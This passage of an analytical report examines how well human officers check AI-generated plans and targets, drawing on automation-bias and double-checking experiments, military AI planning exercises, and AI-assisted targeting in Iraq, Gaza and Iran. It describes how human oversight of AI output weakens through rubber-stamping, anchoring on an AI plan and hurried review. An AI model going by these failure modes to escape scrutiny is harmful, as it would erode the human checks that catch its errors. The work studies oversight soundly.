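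A second review also takes time. If the headquarters has no extra hours, checking every item twice leaves three minutes for each check instead of six. If a three-minute check catches 15 per cent of errors, about 21.7 errors get past both checks, slightly more than get past a single six-minute check.

### Whether crews do better than individuals

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) reports the best-known test of whether a partner protects people from automation bias, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. In a flight simulation, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The pilot used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Software announced most of the events that needed a response, but it failed to announce six and gave six wrong instructions. All the students knew that the software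 could be wrong and that the map and gauges never were. In the pairs, a co-pilot helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems.

On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a co-pilot made no significant difference to either number. Neither telling people that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" on the screen helped significantly. Crews whose training explained the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 against 3.84 with the usual training, but missed just as many events.

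If one person misses 1.85 events out of six, two people watching independently should together miss only about 0.6. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would very probably have detected an improvement that large, but it could easily have missed one of half an event. The co-pilots also had sums to do and could not press the buttons, so they were weaker reviewers than a second officer with a free hour.

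*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments that measured how hard people worked when they shared a monitoring task. Participants did several jobs at once, including cross-checking an automated process, either alone or with a partner. Those who worked with a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the partners did no better than one person. Psychologists call this reduced effort social loafing. It disappeared among people who expected feedback on their own performance, and their teams did better than individuals.

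Newer experiments are more encouraging. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had 60 people look for a rare letter in images resembling mammograms. A coloured frame warned them when they were taking too long. Some worked alone. Others believed that a partner was inspecting the same images before or after them, but never saw the partner's marks, and they worked as hard as those who were alone. Individuals found 40 per cent of the letters. Combining the results of first and second inspectors raised this to 71 per cent, slightly more than the 64 per cent expected from two independent individuals.

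In a second experiment, the second inspectors could see marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct for three quarters of the session and then stopped. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. But when the marks stopped, they found 3.1 of the nine unmarked letters, about as many as people working alone (3.2).

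Cymek suspects that the results differ from earlier ones because these participants had only one task. In a previous experiment by Cymek and Manzey, second checkers had other jobs as well. They checked less when they could see the decisions of a reliable partner, though the pairs still found more defects than individuals did. Staff officers usually have other work too, so the experiments with several tasks are probably the better guide to a headquarters. Cymek also describes a document-checking experiment by Conte and Jacobs, in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. A chief of staff may therefore be least careful when reading work from the section with the best reputation.

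### When everyone reads the same summary

A second person's check can add little to the first. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes observations in which nurses carried out more than 90 per cent of required double-checks, but only about 1 per cent of the checks were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

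Some experimental evidence supports keeping reviewers apart. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people work in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Pairs were more accurate when the partners checked independently than when they checked together. But separation may not always be necessary. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, found that pairs looking for rare masses in mammograms missed substantially fewer than individuals did, whether or not the partners sat in the same room.

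How much a second look helps also depends on why the first one failed. For *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024) showed people the same 200 displays twice and asked them to find a T among many Ls. If people miss a T at random, they have a good chance of seeing it the second time. If something about the display hides it, they will tend to miss it again. The researchers estimated that only 20 to 30 per cent of the misses were of this second kind. That share can rise when the target is hard to see. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people missed a letter on both viewings in 17.8 per cent of displays when one of the two letters was faint, and in 4.8 per cent when both were clear.

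Reviewers who all rely on the same summary can all miss the same error. Suppose the summary gives no clue to 15 of the 30 errors, and each reviewer catches 60 per cent of the other 15. One reviewer catches nine errors, as before. A second reviewer reduces the number missed from 21 to 17.4, but adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 15. If ten reviewers instead worked independently from the underlying files and each caught 30 per cent of all the errors, fewer than one error would get past all ten.

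Reviewers with different strengths may still share a weakness. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, while together they caught 93. Litvak had made all seven of the remaining errors by deleting information. The equivalent in a headquarters is a clinic that nobody has marked on the target map. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so pooling the systems may also have produced many needless objections.

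### What uneventful approvals teach

An officer who has checked fifty correct orders has learned, mostly correctly, that checking seldom finds an error. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, though researchers have studied this effect mainly in visual searches. Kunar and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment in which people missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

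Even experts miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers added 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of those cancers during ordinary screening, but when six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12 per cent. The effect can be much larger for very rare items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a luggage-screening game spotted 92 per cent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

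Weaker checking can cancel out the gain from more accurate software, as in the earlier example, but it does not always. At the miss rates in the 2005 experiment, a reviewer checking 600 items would miss about ten errors if 10 per cent of the items were wrong, but only about two if 1 per cent were.

Some of the misses may be keypress mistakes. Fleck and Mitroff found that people searching for rare targets often saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit, and that many misses disappeared when people could correct their answers. Later studies reviewed by Kunar and colleagues found that allowing corrections worked for easy searches but only reduced the misses in harder ones.

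Boredom may explain more. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each search 1,420 displays and regularly asked them whether their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. It is unclear whether this applies to an officer under pressure, who may be too busy either to daydream or to look properly. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that researchers have seldom studied rare targets together with stress and a need for speed.

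### When the headquarters counts only output

If the headquarters counts only output, an officer who spends twenty minutes on a check and finds nothing appears only to have delayed the order. An officer who approves the order in a minute has a better record, at least until something goes wrong, and by then several other people will have approved it too.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, argues that when reviewers have more than they can handle, they approve items in batches or judge them by the submitter's reputation. They still report the same throughput, so from outside nothing seems to have changed. The paper does not measure this, but people who do routine double-checks report some similar problems. In the survey *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, 28 per cent of nurses agreed that the double-check was often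 a superficial routine, and nearly half said that two colleagues sometimes made the same error. Only 7 per cent thought there were too many checks.

### Telling rubber-stamping from efficient approval

Approving AI advice without a full check can be sensible when errors are rare or do little harm, as the break-even rule showed earlier. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewing AI-written financial briefs checked more when the researchers told it that errors were more common, though not exactly as their theory predicted. Officers who skip full checks for this reason should likewise check more when the software gets worse or mistakes become more harmful. Officers whose checking stays the same whatever the risk may well be rubber-stamping.

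The rejection rate is the easiest sign to misread. In the invented cases below, each headquarters reviews 600 items and rejects nine, or 1.5 per cent.

| Headquarters | Wrong items | Wrong items rejected | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful reviewers | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Less accurate software, hurried reviewers | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Less accurate software, items rejected at random | 30 | about 0.5 | about 29.5 |

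A reviewer who rejects nothing may still be checking carefully. If section chiefs correct the drafts first, as they did in the brigade at Fort Polk, the last officer to approve an order may find nothing left to reject. A headquarters can judge a reviewer by a low rejection rate only if it knows roughly how often the items are wrong at that stage. If 5 per cent of them are wrong and a careful reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors, the chance that the reviewer will reject none of 100 items is less than 2 per cent.

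Comparing review time with a document's length can expose some approvals that involved no real check. A forty-page order with 400 words to a page takes about an hour to read at 250 words a minute. An officer who approves it after ten minutes has not read all of it closely, but may have used the time well by checking every bridge against the engineers' file. If the officer approves it after thirty seconds, they have probably checked almost nothing, unless someone else has already gone through it.

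The time spent on a review is also weak evidence that it was careful. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students inspected images of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot that marked nearly all the defects. Near the end, the robot missed five defects. The students working after the robot found 3.3 of them on average, against 4.2 for those working alone, even though both groups took their time and inspected almost all of each board. The researchers suspect that the students with the robot looked over the boards in the same way but paid less attention.

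Planted errors provide the most direct evidence, because the headquarters knows what the reviewers should have found. An officer who catches 30 per cent of errors would miss ten planted ones in a row only about 3 per cent of the time, so missing all ten is a strong sign of rubber-stamping. Planted errors can also show that people who skip the formal steps still find mistakes. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, participants typically completed only one of seven double-check steps but found or avoided six of eight planted errors and hazards. However, only 55 per cent noticed the patient's documented allergy.

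Reviewers who catch planted errors may still miss other kinds of mistake. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added extra displays with known targets to a search for rare letters. This helped people find the rare letters, but mainly those that resembled the planted ones. If a headquarters plants only errors about weak bridges, its officers may become good at finding those and still overlook a missing clinic.

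## What staff exercises with AI planning tools reported

Armed forces have run more than a dozen exercises with AI planning tools since 2024. The organisers don't report planting errors in the output, which would have shown how well the staffs checked it. They usually report how fast the software worked and sometimes how good its plans were, but not what share of its mistakes the officers caught. None of these exercises showed that a faster pace made officers check less. The clearest case of overreliance is a team at the US Army War College that held on to a flawed AI plan, though haste may have had little to do with it.

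### The Air Force's DASH series

The most precise timings come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each round, companies and a military software team spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building and testing tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to targets. The battle managers use the tools in a simulated fight. The programme is largely reporting on its own work, because most of the published results come from the officers in charge of it and from Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for the wing that hosts the series.

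In DASH-1, in April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers had to work out their options for each thing that appeared in the battle, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. They went through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the new tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell sevenfold and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". If that means the same error rate, the software also produced about three times as many wrong solutions. Because the scenario with the tools came second, some of the gain in speed may have come from practice.

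DASH-2, held that summer, covered the narrower job of choosing the best available weapon for a known target. Major General Robert Claude, of the team that runs the series, told reporters that people had made three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI had made ten in about eight seconds. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people.

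General Claude was more cautious, saying in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that not all of the AI's plans were completely viable and that their faults were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gives the example of software picking a weapon with an infrared (heat-detecting) sensor without allowing for cloud. General Claude blamed the faults on the short development time and expected later versions to do better.

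Both accounts can be true, because people also make faulty plans and the Air Force did not publish how many. But a small error rate matters more when software produces so many solutions. According to Henley, one tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent. Two tools each produced 6,000 or more solutions in an hour. Of every 6,000, about 1,800 would be invalid at 70 per cent validity and 600 at 90 per cent.

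To find the infrared mistake, a reviewer has to know what kind of sensor the weapon carries and look up the weather over the target. The plan may look fine, as did the order that sent tanks over the weak bridge. Neither account of DASH-2 gives the time needed for such checks. People took 16 minutes to write three plans. Writing and checking the AI's ten plans would take longer than that if someone spent more than about 95 seconds checking each one. Checking only the three most promising would allow more than five minutes for each within the same 16 minutes.

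The DASH-3 exercise, held in September 2025 with American, British and Canadian operators, required whole courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans made by people, who took about 19 minutes.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The 97 per cent figure is for the best of several tools, and the company that made it had reworked all the spreadsheets and written guidance so that its software could use them. The operators had about 20 pages to read beforehand and an hour to solve the problems, and the organisers deliberately put them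 under pressure. One problem was to protect a drifting Navy ship, although most of the operators had trained mainly for air operations. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training. None of the tools was ready for use by real planning staffs, and producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model.

The 48 per cent figure therefore comes from hurried people doing unfamiliar work, when relying on accurate software makes the most sense. An experienced staff would probably do better on its usual problems.

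DASH-3 also provides little evidence on whether the developers had fixed the problem with infrared weapons and cloud. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers added effects such as closed airfields by hand. Ohlund said the team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant AI outputs). Henley writes that the organisers monitored the outputs throughout, but this monitoring does not show whether operators working to a deadline would have noticed a false output.

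The published figures compare software working alone with people working alone. They don't show how many plans are valid after people have reviewed the software's work, which a commander would also want to know. That share could be higher than the best tool's 97 per cent if reviewers catch bad plans, or lower if they replace good plans with worse ones. In 100 plans from that tool, a reviewer who rejects one sound plan in 20 would lose about five sound plans and could catch at most three bad ones. The review might still be worthwhile if a bad plan could kill an aircrew.

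The Air Force's assessors judged which plans were valid. If the Air Force had also recorded which of the AI's plans the operators accepted, it could have calculated how often they caught the AI's errors. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools more, and described some of their outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the team a starting point. This suggests that some operators expected to correct the plans, but it doesn't show how well they did so.

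In May 2026, the Air Force combined its tools in a larger experiment called MASH. Three tools, each made by a different team, identified what the crew could act on, matched weapons or other capabilities to it, and built a course of action. If each tool were right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all three steps would be right about 73 per cent of the time. A reviewer who saw a mistake in the final plan might have to trace it through three teams' software.

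In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia says his team had needed 50 to 60 minutes for one task but could do five or six in that time with the tool. The operators also tested the software, looking for weaknesses in its reasoning and reporting them to developers sitting behind them. A staff in a war would have no developers on hand, and finding faults would not be its main job. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund says the data analysis was still under way but early trends showed much faster decisions.

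A Space Force officer led the crew in a further DASH round, reported in September 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured each run, with and without the AI tools, and scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed partway through. Such a change could be a good test of whether crews check the AI's plans, since a plan might be lawful when the software writes it but not when the crew approves it. Henley gives no figures for accuracy or for mistakes that the crew caught.

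### A brigade that planned by hand and wrote with AI

The brigade at Fort Polk used AI to write its orders and to question its plans, but not to develop courses of action. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, says in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that language models are poor at this because they don't really understand three-dimensional space. The three staff officers who wrote for the Modern War Institute object because they think the commander and experienced planners should decide where to concentrate force and how much risk to accept. Bell's objection would weaken if the models got better at reasoning about terrain, but the officers' objection would still apply.

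Working out the plan themselves also gave the officers something to compare the AI's draft with. Section chiefs found wrong unit names, inverted phase lines (map lines used to coordinate unit movement) and map references that sounded plausible but weren't in the original order. Some of the AI's travel times were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The officers credit training and discipline rather than luck for these catches.

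Bell says the brigade could send its battalions a warning order, an early notice that lets them start planning, in less than half an hour. His staff officers say within one hour. According to Bell, the staff spent more time on war games as a result. When the brigade had to defend, its battalions finished their orders 72 hours ahead of time. They put in every planned obstacle, rehearsed, and then added more obstacles. The defence held against an opposing force that launched three simulated chemical attacks and tried to break through with robots.

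Many other factors affect whether a defence holds, and this account comes from the brigade's own commander. It is still the best example from these exercises of a faster headquarters giving subordinate units more time to find faults in a plan.

The brigade's intelligence section used AI to process every short report it received from drones and other sources, more than 25,000 in ten days, or about one every 35 seconds. Neither account describes how anyone checked the results. Even a staff that reads its orders carefully can depend on software to decide which reports anyone reads.

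### Four trials at the Command and General Staff College

On 12 November 2025, 32 students at the Army's Command and General Staff College played a wargame in which a language model decided the results of each turn. Some of the instructors and students who ran the trial describe it in *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal). The students worked in two groups and completed nine turns in less than three hours, while teams working by hand completed one or two. It isn't clear whether each group played nine turns or nine was the total for both. If it was the total, the gain would be roughly half as large.

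After each turn, the AI produced 800 to 1,200 words on losses, positions and supplies, and the officers held a "validation huddle" of 60 to 90 seconds. Reading that much text takes three to five minutes at 250 words a minute, so nobody could have read all of it closely during the huddle. The officers may have divided it up, or read it beforehand, since a whole turn lasted 15 to 25 minutes. No other account of these exercises gives the length of a routine check.

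The students found and corrected some of the model's mistakes. They raised the lethality of the enemy's missiles when the model had underestimated it, and stopped the model from moving supply units that nobody had ordered to move. The AI detected a fuel shortage at a staging base that the students planning supplies had missed. The article reports that students with AI identified 40 per cent more risks and possible developments than those without it, but does not explain how these were counted.

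*US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026), an account by the college's public affairs office, reports that students and faculty prepared with two hours of instruction, which included overriding the AI. Captain Regina Ebell, who helped build the tool, said she had learned not to accept its first answer.

In another wargame at the college, described in Small Wars Journal, the staff stopped to question a result. After three friendly companies attacked more than five enemy companies, the AI put the friendly force at 75 per cent strength and the enemy at 40 per cent. The officers thought this was too optimistic and asked for an explanation. The AI cited the attack's full air and artillery support, which the officers had assumed would have little effect. They reran the turn with weaker support, and the friendly force's remaining strength fell to between 55 and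 70 per cent.

The reruns exposed an assumption that the staff had not noticed and showed that the AI's answers changed in a sensible direction. The article treats this as proof that the AI's logic was sound. But all the answers came from the same system, so a model that greatly overrated air support could have produced the same pattern. An independent check would have compared the losses with an established combat model or data from similar battles.

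The staff also noticed that detailed instructions about friendly actions made the AI favour the friendly side. They ran two versions of the AI side by side and got more realistic results from a shorter prompt. The comparison took extra work, but the article does not say how much.

Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a test of AI in mission analysis, the second step of the Army's planning process. Fourteen students working mostly by hand took about five hours, while two students using AI took two hours, with an hour to set up the software and an hour to generate the products. The timetable includes no separate time for checking. The article rates the AI briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent if the slides that depended on maps and diagrams are excluded. The AI briefing lacked a risk assessment because the students' instructions to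 the software had not covered it.

Equivalence to human work is a poor measure of accuracy, since a briefing that repeated a human mistake would score higher than one that corrected it. The software that assembled the final briefing worked only from what other AI programs had written. It had no access to the original orders, so it could make those programs' mistakes look tidier but could not check their output against the orders.

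In another trial, one officer used AI to play the corps, the headquarters above a division, for two weeks while 61 students acted as the division's staff. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that this medical service officer had little experience of targeting and used AI to write intelligence updates, damage assessments and reports on neighbouring divisions. The officer had to issue guidance on subjects they were poorly placed to check.

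By the third day, the organisers had fed the AI's summaries back into the system as reference material, and the system began to project the enemy's movements five days ahead. Summaries now averaged 20 pages, whereas in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three. At 400 words a page, reading 20 pages closely would take about half an hour, compared with five minutes for three pages.

Feeding summaries back in this way can make a mistake look confirmed. Suppose the AI wrongly reports on Monday that an artillery battery has been destroyed. On Tuesday it cites Monday's summary, and by Wednesday two documents appear to confirm the loss. In this exercise, the AI was helping to invent the enemy, so many such errors would have become part of the story, but in a real headquarters the battery could still fire. The article does not report an error that spread like this, or a test for one.

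The same instructor, Thad Weist, wrote or helped to write the accounts of the second wargame, the mission-analysis test and the corps exercise, so the judgements of how well AI worked in these three separate trials are not independent.

### A team that deferred to the tool and others that left it alone

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), from the Army War College, gives the clearest description of officers depending too much on an AI plan. In a wargame about the Pacific on 18 July 2025, one team had Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using AI at first, but the players asked it for a plan as soon as they were allowed to. The plan looked reasonable but ignored resource limits.

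Thirty minutes into play, the team realised that the plan would not work. Even then, one member said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say that the team was slow to make the necessary changes and nearly lost the game. They attribute this to the team's anchoring on the AI's first answer, which fits the results of the alien-medicine experiment.

The players had enough information to reject the plan and eventually did, so this looks like temporary overreliance. The exercise doesn't show that time pressure caused it, because Wilcox and Metcalf don't compare the team with one that had more time, and they describe their evidence as anecdotal. The article opens with a scene in which an officer has 60 seconds to approve a strike while an AI argues against delay, but the scene is fiction and isn't evidence of what happened in an exercise.

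In another War College case, on 1 July 2025, Army strategists on a basic course used AI while preparing American policy options after a Chinese cyberattack. Their proposal was much less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they did not simply accept its advice. But neither the students' papers nor the AI mentioned Taiwan, an omission the lead facilitator noticed. Wilcox and Metcalf think AI can't make this kind of leap. However, the exercise materials had not mentioned Taiwan either, and one missed topic is little evidence of a permanent limit.

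Planning teams at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College more often used AI too little than too much. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) report on four exercises in the 2024–25 academic year in which a small number of students had access to a language model. Surveys and the vendor's usage records showed that students used it most during mission analysis and less in later steps. They often asked one another instead. Those who kept using it in later steps rated its answers more highly, perhaps because they had become better at asking questions or because dissatisfied users had stopped.

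Students also used the model more for work outside their own field. An artillery officer was keener to use it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner, because he expected it to cover the basics of an unfamiliar subject. In the final exercise, which placed many students in their own fields, they often found the model's answers redundant. Getting help with unfamiliar work is sensible, but it means officers may use AI most where they are least able to spot its mistakes.

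Chapa and Cantu recommend requiring teams to use AI output at fixed points in the planning process. This would address low use, but a team in a hurry could meet the requirement by pasting in an unchecked answer. Their trial recorded how often students used the tool and how useful they found it, but not whether they caught its errors.

### British, Nordic and NATO exercises

In June 2025, Swedish and Norwegian defence colleges compared three student planning teams during Comprehensive Shield, an exercise in Norway. One team followed NATO's usual method without AI, another followed it with AI, and a third used AI with a method based on design and systems thinking. Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise* (2025) reports that the team using AI with the NATO method felt less mental strain and gained deeper insight. The third team used AI less because it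 did not suit their way of working.

Each method was used by only one team, so differences between the teams could explain much of this. Lower mental strain is also hard to interpret. It might leave officers with more attention for checking, or it might come from checking less.

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre ran its first AI wargame experiment in November 2025. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that the AI, when playing on its own, told a coherent story but made critical procedural mistakes. It followed the rules much better after the designers rewrote them in a more structured form. The centre gives no error counts, but its description resembles the Fort Polk officers' warning that AI output can be well written and still wrong.

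In the 2026 British exercise Arrcade Strike, staff at a NATO corps headquarters used Asgard Decide, decision-support software that combines data from several systems. Soldier (2026), the British Army's magazine, reports that the software can cut days of staff work to hours and help an intelligence analyst reduce 1,000 images of important targets to "the 20 that matter". The article does not mention anyone checking a sample of the other 980 for targets the software had missed.

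Some of the most striking figures about AI and staff work are goals or forecasts. Colonel Jeffrey Pickler, quoted by Army Times (2026), said that handling 1,500 targets a day in a European war would be "beyond the human scope". That depends on how many people share the work. Fifty reviewers working ten hours each would have 20 minutes per target. The COA-GPT project aims to cut planning from hours or days to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The Army laboratory that developed COA-GPT took it to a large exercise in July 2026 but left its effect on staff roles for later study.

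### Whether the faster pace reduced checking

The accounts differ in who looked for errors and what they recorded.

| Exercise | Who looked for errors | Published evidence about checking |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 to DASH-3 | Assessors and organisers | Quality of plans, not of operators' reviews |
| MASH, May 2026 | Battle managers acting as testers | No figures |
| DASH, September 2026 | Not stated | No figures |
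| Fort Polk brigade | Section chiefs | Types of error found |
| Staff college, November wargame | Students | Length of checks and some corrections |
| Staff college, other wargame | Students | One result questioned and rerun |
| Staff college, mission analysis | Not stated | Similarity to a human briefing |
| Staff college, AI as corps | Not stated | None |
| War College, Pacific wargame | Players | One flaw noticed 30 minutes into play |
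| Marine planning teams | Not stated | Use and satisfaction only |
| Comprehensive Shield | Not stated | None |
| Joint Warfare Centre wargame | Wargaming staff | General description of errors |
| Arrcade Strike | Not stated | None |

None of these exercises compared how well the same kind of staff checked AI output at two different speeds, so none can show that a faster pace reduced checking. In the November wargame, the pace was fast and the checks were short, but the teams working by hand had no AI output to check. In MASH, battle managers finished each task much faster with the tool, but they may have saved that time on calculation and data entry rather than on checking.

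Several authors warn about overreliance without reporting a case of it. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* warns that officers under time pressure may accept the machine's products uncritically. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* raises a similar concern and argues that training and human oversight will address it, but the trial did not test this. These warnings are reasonable, and some laboratory experiments support them, but they are not evidence from staff exercises.

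The lack of observed cases is also only weak evidence that checking held up, because tool developers, public affairs staff and participants wrote most of the accounts, and few of the exercises had a way to detect missed errors. The War College used GPT-4o, and newer models would probably make fewer of the mistakes that its players found, but this doesn't establish how carefully officers would look for the remaining ones.

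Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* describes military experiments of this kind as "weakly instrumented" and recommends that every major wargame that uses AI compare staffs with and without it. Scale AI makes Donovan and would benefit from more trials of such tools, but its complaint is consistent with the record. The proposed comparisons cover planning speed, the quality of courses of action, risk identification and performance under pressure, but not the share of the software's errors that a staff catches.

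## Rapid approval of targets in Iraq, Gaza and Iran

Some errors that staff exercises don't count come to light in war, because people ask what happened when a strike hits the wrong place and kills someone. Much less is known about how targets were checked, because armed forces rarely publish who reviewed a target, for how long or against what evidence. Most accounts of hurried approval therefore come from unnamed officers or leaks.

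### A minute to judge a missile

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air and missile defence battery shot down a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had taught them little about recognising false alarms. On 2 April, another Patriot battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 fighter after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

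The British board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But the crew believed a missile was coming towards them, and if it had been real, waiting could have killed them. They also lacked a full picture of the airspace, because some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

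False alarms were likely to outnumber real missiles. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft in that campaign and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot batteries engaged. If the software had misclassified one flight in 1,000, crews would have faced 41 false alarms, more than four for every real missile.

### Twenty seconds and the Lavender list

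In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who described reviewing possible targets quickly, although they faced no incoming missile and could in principle have spent an hour on each name. They said that a system called Lavender scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and that at one point it marked about 37,000 people as suspects. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that the person was a man.

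At that speed, a single officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The officers said that the army had checked a sample early in the war, found the system right about 90 per cent of the time, and then let them adopt its list without looking at the raw intelligence. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. Checking that the target is a man can catch some of those errors, since the armed groups have few women. It can't identify a civilian who shares a militant's name or uses a militant's old phone, and the officers described both kinds of mistake.

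Time pressure explains only part of why officers checked so little. They said that superiors kept pressing them for more targets, but the rules also let them skip the raw intelligence, so ten more minutes per name would have changed little. Spending 20 minutes checking every name would have taken about 12,300 hours, or 30 officers working ten hours a day for six weeks. That is a lot of work, but possible for an army at war.

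The Israeli army denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said army rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

The two sides agree that a database existed and that analysts used it. The officers' description of the software also has some outside support. In a 2023 lecture, which the *Guardian* later reported, an officer from the Israeli signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find members of Hamas. The 20-second figure is harder to confirm. Nobody outside the army has published records of how long reviews took, and a rule requiring an independent examination doesn't show that analysts carried one out.

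Later articles repeat the claim without adding evidence. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) quotes +972's conclusion that people's role in deciding who was a militant had been "pushed aside", and Responsible Statecraft cites +972 for the claim that approvals took a few seconds. Both articles rely on accounts from the same six officers.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States first publicly linked AI to particular strikes in February 2024. According to Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that algorithms from Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven Smart System, had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. Local reports put the civilian deaths at up to three, and the Defense Department later acknowledged one civilian casualty. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control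 it*, when the department was asked about AI's part in civilian deaths in Iraq that year, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used. If a headquarters can't tell which targets came from software, it can't calculate how often the software was wrong or how many of its errors officers caught.

The war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, involved far more targets. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to Klare. That is an average of about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

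Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that the war was validating the department's approach and that wider use of Maven had cut the time it takes to coordinate targeting. Manson accepts that the system is fast but thinks the ability to cross-check its output is quietly declining. Neither says how many minutes were spent on each target or how many errors reviewers caught.

The 86 seconds, like the 48 seconds in The Cove's essay, are the time between strikes, not the time available to review each target. If a careful check takes 20 minutes, fourteen officers working 12-hour shifts could check 1,000 targets in two days, as long as they had current evidence to check them against.

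Faster targeting can also kill more civilians without anyone making a mistake. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes how decision-support systems affect human judgement from how they affect the number of lawful targets an army can find and attack. More careful vetting would not change the second effect, because lawful targets would pass.

### How a school stayed on the target list

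Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, on land that had once been part of the base.

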